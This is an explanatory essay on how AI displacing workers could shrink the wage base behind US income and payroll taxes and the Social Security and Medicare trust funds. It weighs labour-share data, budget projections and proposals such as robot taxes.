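# Will AI erode the taxes on wages that fund governments and social insurance?

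## How governments depend on wages, and whether the labour share has fallen

Most governments raise much of their money from taxes on work. Personal income tax falls on wages and most other income, while payroll taxes fall only on wages, and governments usually earmark them for pensions, health care or unemployment benefits. The revenue from each tax depends on its tax base, which is the total income, spending or property on which a tax falls. If AI takes over much of the work that people are now paid to do, income would move from workers to the owners of machines, software and companies, and the wage base would shrink relative to the economy. Growth might more than make up for that, or it might not. The effect on revenue depends largely on the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits (the rest is the capital share), and on how differently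 a government taxes labour and capital income.

### From the pay packet to the Treasury

American employers withhold income tax and payroll tax from wages and send them to the Treasury. Income tax rates rise with income. Payroll tax rates are flat, and the Social Security and Medicare Trustees list them in *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The worker and the employer each pay 6.2 percent of wages for Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme. Each also pays 1.45 percent for the hospital part of Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. On a $60,000 salary, each pays $4,590 in payroll tax. The self-employed pay both halves.

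In 2026, the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's earnings. The Medicare tax applies to all earnings, and individuals pay an extra 0.9 percent on earnings over $200,000. If a job paying $500,000 disappears, Social Security therefore loses no more revenue than if a job paying $184,500 does, but the income tax loses far more.

The Treasury estimates how much of the tax withheld from wages is income tax and how much is payroll tax, then corrects the split later. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) records a correction of $34 billion towards payroll tax in 2024 and $4 billion towards income tax in 2025. Small year-to-year changes in the two taxes' published shares therefore mean little.

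The bigger differences come from what is counted as tax on labour. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give the highest figure, 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, by treating all individual income and payroll taxes as taxes on labour income. This overstates labour's share, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of unincorporated businesses. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, start from nearly the same total, with 36 percent from payroll taxes and 49 percent from individual income taxes. They then subtract the roughly one fifth of income tax that falls on business and investment income, which lowers the 49 percent to about 39 and the total to about three quarters. That total still includes tax on retirement income. If wages alone bring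 in two thirds of income tax, the total drops to about 69 percent. Estimates of "two thirds" are based on this narrower count.

On average, other rich countries rely less on taxing wages than the US does. In the OECD's *Revenue Statistics*, personal income taxes and social security contributions together bring in a little under half of all tax revenue in the average member country. The US share is roughly two thirds, including state and local taxes. Korinek and Lockwood point to the value-added tax (VAT), a tax on household spending that many advanced countries rely on and the US federal government does not have. But a country can have a VAT and still rely on wages to fund its pensions and health care. In Germany, social contributions alone supply more than a third of tax revenue.

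### Trust funds and their depletion dates

A US trust fund is a government account that receives earmarked money and may pay only the benefits that the law assigns to it. The fund lends any surplus to the Treasury by buying special government bonds, which earn interest, and cashes them when it takes in less than it pays out. Once the bonds run out, the fund can pay only what comes in each month, and benefits fall to match unless Congress changes the law.

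Payroll taxes supplied 91 percent of the retirement fund's income in 2025, 96 percent of the disability fund's and 87 percent of the Medicare hospital fund's. Medicare's other fund, which covers doctors and prescription drugs, gets about three quarters of its income from the Treasury's general revenue and most of the rest from premiums. Both adjust every year to cover costs, so the fund cannot run out of money, and a shortage of wage taxes would instead increase the federal deficit.

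Social Security's retirement fund paid out $1,449 billion in 2025 and took in $1,249 billion, which reduced its reserves by $200 billion to $2,338 billion. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees, who by law report on the funds each year, expect those reserves to run out in the last quarter of 2032, when income would cover 78 percent of promised benefits. They expect Medicare's hospital fund to run out in the second quarter of 2033, when income would cover 89 percent of its benefits. If Congress merged the retirement and disability funds, the combined reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034.

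CBO agrees with the Trustees on the retirement fund, but its figures imply a much later depletion date for Medicare's hospital fund. *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, reports that CBO expects the retirement fund to run out in fiscal year 2032. It puts the average benefit cut in the years that follow at 28 percent. The Trustees' 22 percent is the cut at the moment of depletion, and it grows afterwards. By extending CBO's figures, CRFB estimates that the hospital fund will run out around 2040, about seven years later than the Trustees project.

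The Trustees attribute this year's worse outlook to lower assumptions about births and immigration, which mean fewer workers and less taxable pay, and to a July 2025 tax law that reduced what the funds collect from income tax on benefits. They do not mention AI as a reason. If AI reduced the retirement fund's payroll tax income by a tenth, the fund would lose about $113 billion a year, on top of a gap that already stood at $200 billion.

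### The arithmetic of a falling labour share

Let s be the labour share, tL the tax rate on labour income and tK the rate on capital income. Labour income is s times GDP and capital income is (1 − s) times GDP, so revenue as a share of GDP is s × tL + (1 − s) × tK. Rearranged, that is:

revenue / GDP = tK + s(tL − tK)

When a government taxes labour income more heavily than capital income, a shift from labour to capital reduces its revenue by the amount shifted multiplied by the difference between the two tax rates. If the rates were equal, the shift would not change revenue.

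In an illustration with round numbers, a hypothetical country taxes labour income at 25 percent, including 15 percentage points of payroll tax, and capital income at 15 percent. Its labour share then falls from 60 to 50 percent.

| Revenue as a percentage of GDP | Labour share 60% | Labour share 50% | Growth in GDP that restores the old amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | 9.0 | 7.5 | 20% |
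| Other tax on labour | 6.0 | 5.0 | 20% |
| Tax on capital | 6.0 | 7.5 | none needed |
| Total | 21.0 | 20.0 | 5% |

A very large shift of income away from wages lowers total government revenue by one percentage point of GDP, and 5 percent economic growth makes up the loss. Payroll tax revenue needs 20 percent growth because it recovers only when the total wage bill does. The treasury could therefore remain well funded while the pension fund became insolvent, unless lawmakers transferred money to the fund.

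The result is sensitive to tK, the tax rate on capital income. If tK is 5 percent instead of 15, the same shift cuts revenue from 17 to 15 percent of GDP, and GDP would have to grow by more than 13 percent to make up the loss. Estimates of how lightly the US taxes capital are disputed, and the rate changes over time. Corporate income tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to CBO figures reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Yet profits rose by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The 2025 tax law is probably a large part of the reason receipts fell. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) explains that firms can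 now deduct the full cost of equipment and research immediately. This postpones some tax as well as reducing it, so one year's drop exaggerates the lasting loss. For now, though, income has shifted towards capital without a matching rise in the tax collected on it.

People who argue about whether AI will "erode" wage taxes often mean different things by the word. Some mean that revenue will fall after adjusting for inflation. Others mean that it will fall as a share of GDP, which economic growth does not reverse. In the example above, the share stays at 20 percent however large the economy becomes. Still others mean that revenue will fall relative to promised spending, which can happen even if it does not fall by the other two measures.

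The last of these already describes the United States. Total federal receipts rose by $142 billion in those same nine months, with income and payroll taxes both up, but spending rose by $178 billion. According to CRFB, CBO expects revenue to rise from 17.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 17.8 percent in 2036, and spending to rise from 23.1 to 24.4 percent. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) reports that Social Security and Medicare will cost 2.7 percent of GDP more than payroll taxes and premiums bring in this year, and an average of 5.2 percent of GDP more from 2047 to 2056. If AI reduced wages, the lost payroll tax would widen that gap.

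### What has happened to the labour share

There are several labour shares, and at the moment they point in different directions.

The official measure of the labour share covers businesses outside farming. It divides workers' pay and benefits, including an estimate for the self-employed, by the value of what those businesses produce. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), put the share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes a lower figure, 52.8 percent, for the second quarter, but BLS has since revised its data, and the second-quarter figure must have been raised if 53.0 is now the record low. According to Reuters, the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites 63.9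 percent for the start of 2000, from data that BLS published in 2017 and has since revised. The share therefore appears to have fallen by about ten points in a quarter of a century.

A simpler measure divides employee compensation by gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes generated by production across the whole economy. It leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work, so it gives a lower figure. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports 49.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

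Both of these are gross measures, meaning that they count depreciation, the wearing out and ageing of equipment, buildings and software, as part of the income that does not go to workers. But nobody can live on that money, because firms must spend it to replace what wears out or becomes outdated. Depreciation also grows as firms move from buildings that last fifty years to computers that last five. A net measure excludes it. Michel, who writes on tax for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also excludes taxes and finds that labour's share of what remains is close to its long-run average of 69 percent. The share rose until the early 2000s, dipped modestly and then recovered. On that evidence, Michel rejects the claim that labour has lost out to capital.

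That is a serious point about whether capitalists are taking a larger slice of spendable income, but it is much less reassuring about taxes. In an economy with output of 100, if depreciation and indirect taxes absorb 20, workers with a 69 percent share of the remaining 80 get 55.2. If depreciation then rises by 5, they get 69 percent of 75, or 51.75. The net share has not changed, but the wage base has lost about three and a half points of GDP. Capital taxes do not replace the lost revenue, because firms deduct depreciation from their taxable profits. Gross measures are therefore the better guide to payroll revenue relative to GDP.

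Michel's article also dates from June 2026, before the latest falls. BEA's reported profits are net of depreciation, and after jumping in the second quarter they rose by another $206 billion in the third. Two increases of that size, in an economy of about $33 trillion, make it hard to attribute the 2026 decline to depreciation alone. The net labour share has probably fallen this year too, but it is unclear by how much.

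Pay is still rising. BLS found that hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent over the year after inflation, and hours worked rose 0.2 percent. The wage base is still growing, but more slowly than the economy.

### Why it fell before AI

Economists have debated the causes of the earlier decline in the labour share for about fifteen years without reaching agreement. News reports tend to list weaker unions, the move of factories overseas and automation, as GDN Online did in its coverage of the second-quarter figures. Four explanations in the research literature relate most directly to technology.

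Automation is the obvious explanation for a fall in the labour share. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) separate displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people did, from the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. From 1947 to 1987 the two effects roughly cancelled out, each changing labour demand by a little under half a percent a year. From 1987 to 2017 displacement lowered labour demand by about 0.7 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by only about 0.35 percent. The weakness is that they infer both effects largely from changes in each industry's labour share, which is what they are trying to explain, although they do find more displacement in industries that adopted more automation technology.

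*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributes roughly half of the worldwide decline to cheaper capital goods. Computers and other equipment became much cheaper relative to everything else, so firms bought more of them and relied less on workers. This explanation holds only if firms can replace workers with machines fairly easily, and many other estimates suggest that they cannot. It also overlaps with automation, since cheap computers are a good part of why firms automate.

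Other researchers attribute the fall in the labour share to the rise of dominant firms. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used US census data on businesses and found that the typical firm's labour share had hardly fallen. Instead, sales had shifted towards very large, very productive companies that pay out a small part of their revenue in wages. The labour share fell more in industries that became more concentrated. Technology may well have helped those companies gain market share, but on this account the labour share could have fallen without machines replacing workers.

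The fall in the US labour share may be due to a change in accounting. US statisticians once treated firms' spending on software and research as a running cost, but now treat it as investment. This raises measured output and credits all of the increase to capital, which lowers labour's share. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this treatment accounts for the entire decline. The new accounting is defensible, since software is an asset, but the finding challenges the reading of the gross series as a record of workers losing their jobs to machines. Developing AI models is the same kind of spending, so as it grows it will push the measured labour share down even where no worker loses a job.

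Technology has very likely lowered the labour share somewhat, through cheaper equipment and automation, but studies differ widely on the size of the effect. Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI of the present kind can have had little to do with that part.

The cause of the drop in 2026 is harder to judge, because national accounts record who receives income but not which technology produced it. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and hourly pay at 2.9 percent. One would expect this gap if AI were raising output and owners were keeping the gain, but it also appears in many ordinary quarters when profits grow faster than pay. Large-scale replacement of workers should reduce total hours worked, and hours have risen slightly. A few occupations could still have lost work without lowering the total.

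Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech reported by Reuters that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but he pointed to signs that in some sectors AI was already replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones. He said the future of the labour share depends on competition among AI companies. If they compete hard, AI could become a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, much as the internet did. If a handful of firms dominate, more of the income would go to their owners and labour's share would keep falling.

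## Whether economic growth would make up for lost wage taxes

### The case for erosion

If AI lowered the labour share far enough, no tax rate on wages could keep revenue from falling as a share of output. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows formally that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one. A government cannot collect more than workers earn, so the labour share sets a ceiling. With a labour share of 60 percent, a 40 percent tax on wages raises 24 percent of GDP. With a labour share of 5 percent, the same tax raises 2 percent, and doubling the rate would raise at most 4 percent. The actual ceiling is lower because people work less as the tax on their pay rises, which Korinek and Lockwood's model allows for.

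This does not establish that the capital share will get anywhere near 100 percent. Korinek and Lockwood set the capital share in their model themselves. They justify a high one by assuming that AI and robots become able to do essentially all economically valuable work, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people might still want some goods and services from other people. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites theoretical work in which the capital share may level off well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything. The result is also about revenue as a share of GDP. If the labour share fell from 60 to 6 percent while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would stay the same.

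In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), International Monetary Fund staff warned of a milder version of this problem, in which AI could shift more income towards capital. They advised governments to strengthen their general taxes on capital income and not to create a special tax on AI, because they thought such a tax would hold back productivity. The United States has since weakened its taxes on capital income through the immediate deductions in its 2025 tax law.

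RAND's work covers less extreme cases. Price and Suresh model both the full replacement of human labour and a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce. The smaller case is plausible. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be among the most affected. Losing these jobs would reduce income tax revenue by more than losing the same number of jobs with average pay.

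Price and Suresh divide the possible outcomes by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or must sell at cost.

| | AI sold at monopoly prices | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find new jobs | A temporary loss of wage taxes, with some extra tax on AI profits | A temporary loss of wage taxes, with little extra profit to tax |
| Displaced workers do not find new jobs | Most of the lost wages become profits, which bear a much lower tax rate | Most of the lost wages disappear from the tax base |

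Even the outcomes in the top row are costly. Price and Suresh compare the shock to a recession, even assuming the new jobs pay about as well as the old ones. In the bottom-left cell, Congress would have to roughly double the corporate tax rate to collect as much from the profits as it had from the wages.

Cheap AI can benefit customers without creating taxable income, which explains the right-hand column. Suppose a firm replaces an analyst on $200,000 a year with software. A monopolist could charge nearly $200,000 for it, and the 21 percent corporate tax would bring in up to $42,000. If several companies sold similar software that cost $5,000 to run, the price would fall to about $5,000. The firm's rivals would buy it too, and competition would lead them all to pass the saving on to customers. Customers would gain about $195,000, but no one would report that gain as income on a tax return.

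Price and Suresh also suggest that widespread price cuts could shrink GDP in dollars, and tax revenue with it, even if the economy produced as much as before. That seems less certain, because the Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation. If it hit that target, other prices and incomes would rise to offset the cheaper services. Total income in dollars would then hold up, although more of it might go to owners of capital.

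Countries without large AI companies may also have no right to tax the profits from AI that replaces their workers if, as Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* explains, those profits go mainly to companies headquartered abroad. If a German insurer replaced its clerks with an American model, Germany would lose the income tax and social contributions on their wages, and much of the profit would arise outside Germany.

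### The case for growth

These examples follow one job at a time and leave out economic growth, which is central to the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Total wages can rise even if labour receives a smaller share of the economy, provided the economy grows enough. Tabarrok supposes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year and labour would receive 60 percent of GDP. If AI raised growth to 5 percent, the economy would be about 34 percent larger after ten years than without AI. The labour share could then fall to about 45 percent before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. With 10 percent growth, the share could fall to about 28 percent.

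A model from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, produces a similar result over a shorter period. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the paper's observation that total labour income ends up almost exactly where it would have been without AI, because GDP is about a third higher. Korinek also showed, with Lockwood, that labour taxes can dwindle to almost nothing. That finding is compatible with this scenario because it describes the end of a process of which the scenario covers only the first few years.

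But wage taxes could fall even if total wages held steady, because the tax on a given wage bill depends on who earns it. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Tabarrok's arithmetic also works only if growth accompanies the fall in the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but barely raise output. AI of this kind could reduce wage taxes more than a more capable AI would. If AI cut the labour share from 60 to 55 percent and raised GDP by only 2 percent, total wages would fall by about 6.5 percent.

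The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that even ordinary growth would make up for lost wage taxes. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* starts from a labour share of 57 percent and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion. It calculates that for revenue to stay below that level, the share would have to fall to 52 percent within one year, 47 percent by the second year and about 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF calls this close to implausible, because the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year over the last 73 years and displaced workers have always moved into new occupations.

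The thresholds look so extreme partly because ITIF does not adjust for inflation. With a constant labour share, its revenue figure rises about 4 percent in one year, from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion, and roughly half of that increase is inflation. With growth of 2 percent, which is closer to the historical US rate after inflation, the same method gives thresholds of 55 percent in the first year and 39 percent by the tenth. An 18-point fall in the labour share over a decade would still be very large, but the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario includes a 15-point fall by 2030.

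ITIF also weakens its own case by assuming, for simplicity, that labour income is taxed at 17 percent and income that shifts to capital is not taxed at all. If capital income were taxed at 15 percent, the Treasury would lose 2 cents on each dollar that shifted, not 17. After a few years of normal growth, no fall in the labour share could then push revenue below its starting point. The 17 percent rate is probably too low, though. It implies that labour supplies only 57 percent of federal revenue, while Korinek and Lockwood put the share at about three quarters. A rate of 22 percent would match their figure and raise the loss to 7 cents per dollar.

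The bigger weakness is that ITIF's test compares future revenue with current revenue rather than with future spending. CBO expects federal spending to grow faster than GDP until 2036, so a government that collected the same amount in 2036 as it does now would pass ITIF's test but fall far short of its spending. ITIF has good reason to doubt that revenue will collapse, but its model cannot show that revenue will be sufficient.

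### What the budget models project

According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO's projections already assume that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. Productivity growth here means growth in output from given amounts of labour and capital. The estimates below are for effects beyond those already in CBO's projections.

TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reproduces the main estimates of John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale. With rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, higher than CBO projects. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift towards capital would cost the Treasury about half of the extra revenue that growth would otherwise bring in.

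That gain is small next to the deficit. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit in 2030, about ten times the gain, and that revenue hardly changes in Yale's slow-growth scenario. The optimistic scenario in an article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) yields more, $1 trillion a year in new net revenue by 2036, but that is still only roughly a third of the deficit that CBO projects for that year.

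CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much lower debt would be that year if AI sped up productivity growth and Congress made no policy changes.

| Who gets the extra income | Extra productivity growth per year | Loss of workers | Reduction in debt after 30 years | Resulting debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to their income | 0.5 points | None | 39% of GDP | 136% of GDP |
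| The richest fifth, from work and capital | 0.5 points | None | 49% | 126% |
| The richest fifth, from work and capital | 0.5 points | 2% | About 49% | About 126% |
| Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 1 point | 6% | 49% | 126% |
| The richest fifth, from work and capital | 1 point | 6% | 94% | 81% |

In the first case, GDP is 16 percent higher after 30 years, and tax revenue in dollars grows at roughly the same rate. Revenue as a share of GDP rises slightly because Congress has tied tax thresholds to prices or left them fixed, so rising real incomes push people into higher brackets. That accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 7 come from the effects of a larger economy and higher interest rates on the existing debt.

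The remaining 30 points come from spending that lags behind the economy. Social Security raises existing pensions only in line with prices, for example, and Dynan and colleagues assume that the programmes Congress funds each year shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP. They doubt that spending would keep lagging. Federal revenue and most federal spending outside the largest benefit programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. If Congress let non-interest spending keep pace with GDP, about 9 of the 39 points would be left. Politicians would also face demands to help people who lost their jobs. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Fortune (2026) that the benefit depends on the size of the productivity gain and on how much the government has to spend in response.

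Greater inequality reduces the debt further, though it doesn't benefit most households. The richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for everyone, so the government collects more when the new income goes to them. These progressive rates also explain why RAND is so worried about the loss of well-paid jobs.

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of moving income from labour to capital. Growth twice as fast would reduce debt by 94 percent of GDP if labour shared in the gains, but by only 49 percent if all the gains went to capital. The results differ because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 percent on the new income if it all goes to capital, and 25.9 percent if labour shares in it.

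Dynan and colleagues reach 15 percent by dividing AI's capital income into two types. The first is the normal return, the profit just sufficient to make an investment worthwhile. CBO estimates that new investments of this kind face a tax rate of about 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings, and Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average. The second type is income from existing assets, plus rent, meaning profit above the normal return. Companies pay 21 percent tax on this income, and shareholders pay an assumed rate of only 9 percent on what remains, because they can defer capital gains tax for years and their heirs can escape it. The combined rate is 28 percent (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). Dynan and colleagues assume that half of AI's capital income will be of each type, which gives an average of 19 percent, and then reduce it to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

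The rate depends heavily on the assumption that half of the income is normal return. If it were all rent or income from existing assets, the rate would be 28 percent before evasion, which is more than the 25.9 percent for the richest fifth. If it were all normal return, the rate would be 10 percent. A few dominant AI companies with large profits would therefore be much better for tax revenue than many competitors earning just enough to justify their data centres. This is RAND's distinction between monopoly prices and prices at cost, and nobody yet knows which the industry will charge.

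The estimate of 49 percent may also be too favourable, because Dynan and colleagues do not count the tax lost when AI replaces workers and some existing income moves from wages to capital. They say the effect might be small if the displaced workers were mostly low-paid, but RAND expects the opposite.

Taken together, the budget models support ITIF on whether revenue would fall. AI that substantially raises growth would probably bring in more tax than the government would otherwise have collected, even with a much lower labour share. But the models do not suggest that growth would pay for everything the government has promised. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes that debt keeps rising even with strong AI growth, and in the table it falls below today's level only when growth is fast and labour shares in the gains.

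### Why the trust funds are more exposed

Payroll taxes finance Social Security and Medicare's hospital fund, so growth helps these funds only if it raises taxable wages. In the scenario where all the gains go to capital, GDP is 35 percent higher after three decades, but 6 percent fewer people work, and those who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. If the people who lost their jobs had earned average taxable pay, payroll tax revenue would be about 6 percent lower than without AI. At today's scale, the retirement fund would lose roughly $68 billion a year, even though the government's overall finances improve in this scenario.

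The cap on taxable earnings, $184,500 in 2026, limits how much Social Security gains or loses when high earners' pay changes. If AI doubled the pay of someone who already earned $200,000, Social Security would collect no more tax. Dynan and colleagues therefore expect payroll tax revenue to suffer when the richest fifth get all the gains, even as income tax revenue rises. The cap also reduces the loss when highly paid people have to take worse-paid jobs. If a lawyer's pay fell from $400,000 to $120,000, the Social Security tax from worker and employer would fall from $22,878 to $14,880, a drop of 35 percent after a pay cut of 70 percent. Medicare's payroll tax has no cap, so its hospital fund would lose more from such a pay cut and gain more from rising pay at the top.

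Social Security benefits adjust slowly to wages. The programme ties a new retiree's first benefit to average wages and afterwards raises it only with prices. When wages grow faster, payroll tax revenue rises at once, while benefits catch up only as new people retire. When wages grow more slowly, new retirees get smaller benefits than they otherwise would have, which offsets part of the lost revenue over several decades. These smaller benefits would save little before the retirement fund's reserves run out in 2032, because most of the benefits due by then will go to people who have already retired.

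The adjustment also depends on average pay per worker, and AI could reduce total pay without reducing the average. If it eliminated jobs and left everyone else's wages unchanged, the fund would lose revenue while the starting benefits for a full career rose as fast as before. If most of the lost jobs were low-paid, average pay would rise, and so would those benefits. As Dynan and colleagues point out, people who spent years out of work would eventually receive smaller pensions. Some of the saving would therefore come from the people AI had hurt most.

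Medicare has no comparable adjustment. CBO assumes that in the long run Medicare spending per person grows with GDP per person, plus an amount for rising health costs. If AI raised GDP but not wages, the hospital fund's costs would grow with the economy while its payroll taxes fell behind.

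## What governments could tax instead of wages

If wages stop keeping pace with the economy, governments can tax household spending, the capital of AI companies or the machines that replace workers. Taxing machines sounds like the most direct remedy, and some economists think the US tax system currently does the opposite by rewarding firms for automating.

### Whether US taxes favour machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was at least 25.5 percent. They estimated that the rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after Congress cut business taxes in 2017.

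The tax estimate for labour combines the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for workers outside the top 5 percent of earners. It also allows for benefits such as health insurance, which are untaxed but which workers value at only about 65 cents per dollar of cost. The estimate for capital combines the corporate tax that companies actually paid with the taxes on shareholders and lenders, and adjusts for deductions for interest and depreciation.

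They put these rates into a model in which firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Suppose a worker would do a job for $75 and tax takes a quarter of pay, so the employer has to offer $100. The employer will choose a machine that does the job for $90, even though the worker's time would have cost society less. In the model, the best tax rates were about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, and moving to them raised employment by 4.02 percent. With existing rates unchanged and a tax of about 10 percent added on automating tasks in which people still have the advantage, employment rose by 1.14 percent.

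Michel objects that payroll taxes mostly reduce take-home pay rather than make workers more expensive to hire. If the worker in the example had few alternatives and accepted $90, keeping $67.50 after tax, the employer would gain nothing by buying the machine. So the strength of the bias depends on how much wages adjust to the tax.

The other objection concerns expensing, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an investment from taxable profit in the year it invests. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, Watson regards this as equal treatment because firms already deduct wages immediately. Michel agrees, and adds that the very low tax rate on capital is largely an artefact of timing, because expensing postpones tax.

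Suppose a company buys a $100 machine that earns $110 a year later and is then worthless. If the tax rate is 21 percent and the company can deduct the full cost immediately, which is called expensing, it saves $21 in tax now and pays $23.10 next year. The government has in effect lent it $21 at 10 percent interest. The company earns 10 percent on the $79 of its own money, the same return it would earn with no tax. If it had to wait a year to deduct the cost, it would pay $2.10 in tax and earn only 7.9 percent.

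The shift in timing from expensing is valuable enough to cancel the tax on an investment that earns only the normal return, but it does not cancel the tax on rent. If the machine earned $150, the company would pay $31.50 in tax. That is $8.40 more than the loan and its interest, or 21 percent of the extra $40.

The economist Eric Zwick raised a narrower timing objection in a comment published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. The paper's tax rate for capital may be too low because it relies partly on the tax companies paid each year, which expensing lowers at first and raises later. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) avoids this problem by counting tax over an investment's whole life and giving less weight to later payments. It still finds very low rates, and the 2025 tax law, which made expensing permanent for equipment and software and extended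 it to factories, lowered them further.

| New corporate investment | Effective tax rate before the 2025 law | Rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

A negative rate is a subsidy. These rates apply only to the normal return, so they matter to a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine but are a poor guide to the tax on a very profitable company. Michel cites average tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s percent, close to the rate on labour. The United States barely taxes the decision to automate, but it taxes the large profits that might follow at roughly the rate on wages.

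The employment estimates are less certain than the tax rates. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labour does. Zwick pointed to research in which capital responds roughly 10 to 20 times as strongly as they assume. If that is right, a high tax on capital would do much more damage.

Governments could also narrow the gap by taxing labour less. Bruegel's *Taxing robots* (2017), a survey of the debate, includes a proposal to cut payroll taxes, which weigh most on low earners. That would make people cheaper to employ but take money from pension and health funds that are already running short.

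### Taxing robots

Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, quotes the best-known case for a robot tax, made by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Gates pointed out that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income. If a robot does the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He hoped the tax would slow automation for a while and pay for other kinds of jobs.

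Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied a few weeks later in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). He asked why Gates had singled out robots when word processors, airport check-in kiosks and even vaccines also reduce the need for workers. He doubted that anyone, least of all the tax authorities, could separate labour-saving machines from those that help workers. His deeper objection was that if 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough robot tax would stop them, and society would lose the extra output. Summers would rather allow the robots and use other taxes to compensate the people they displace.

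A theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971 supports this view. They showed that a government that can freely tax what people earn and buy should not tax the goods that firms use in production. It can reach any distribution of income it wants by taxing people directly, and it then has more output to distribute. A tax on machines makes firms produce less from the same resources and achieves nothing that the other taxes could not.

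The theorem assumes that the government can compensate the losers. Real income taxes depend on how much a person earns, so they cannot distinguish a warehouse worker whose skills have lost their value from someone with the same pay who has lost nothing. A robot tax helps the worker indirectly by keeping up demand for the work. A small tax does little harm because it deters only the purchase of robots that were barely worth buying. Korinek and Lockwood, citing work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, accept this exception to the theorem, but only while steering technology can still protect wages. Once machines do almost everything better than people, making them slightly more expensive no longer helps.

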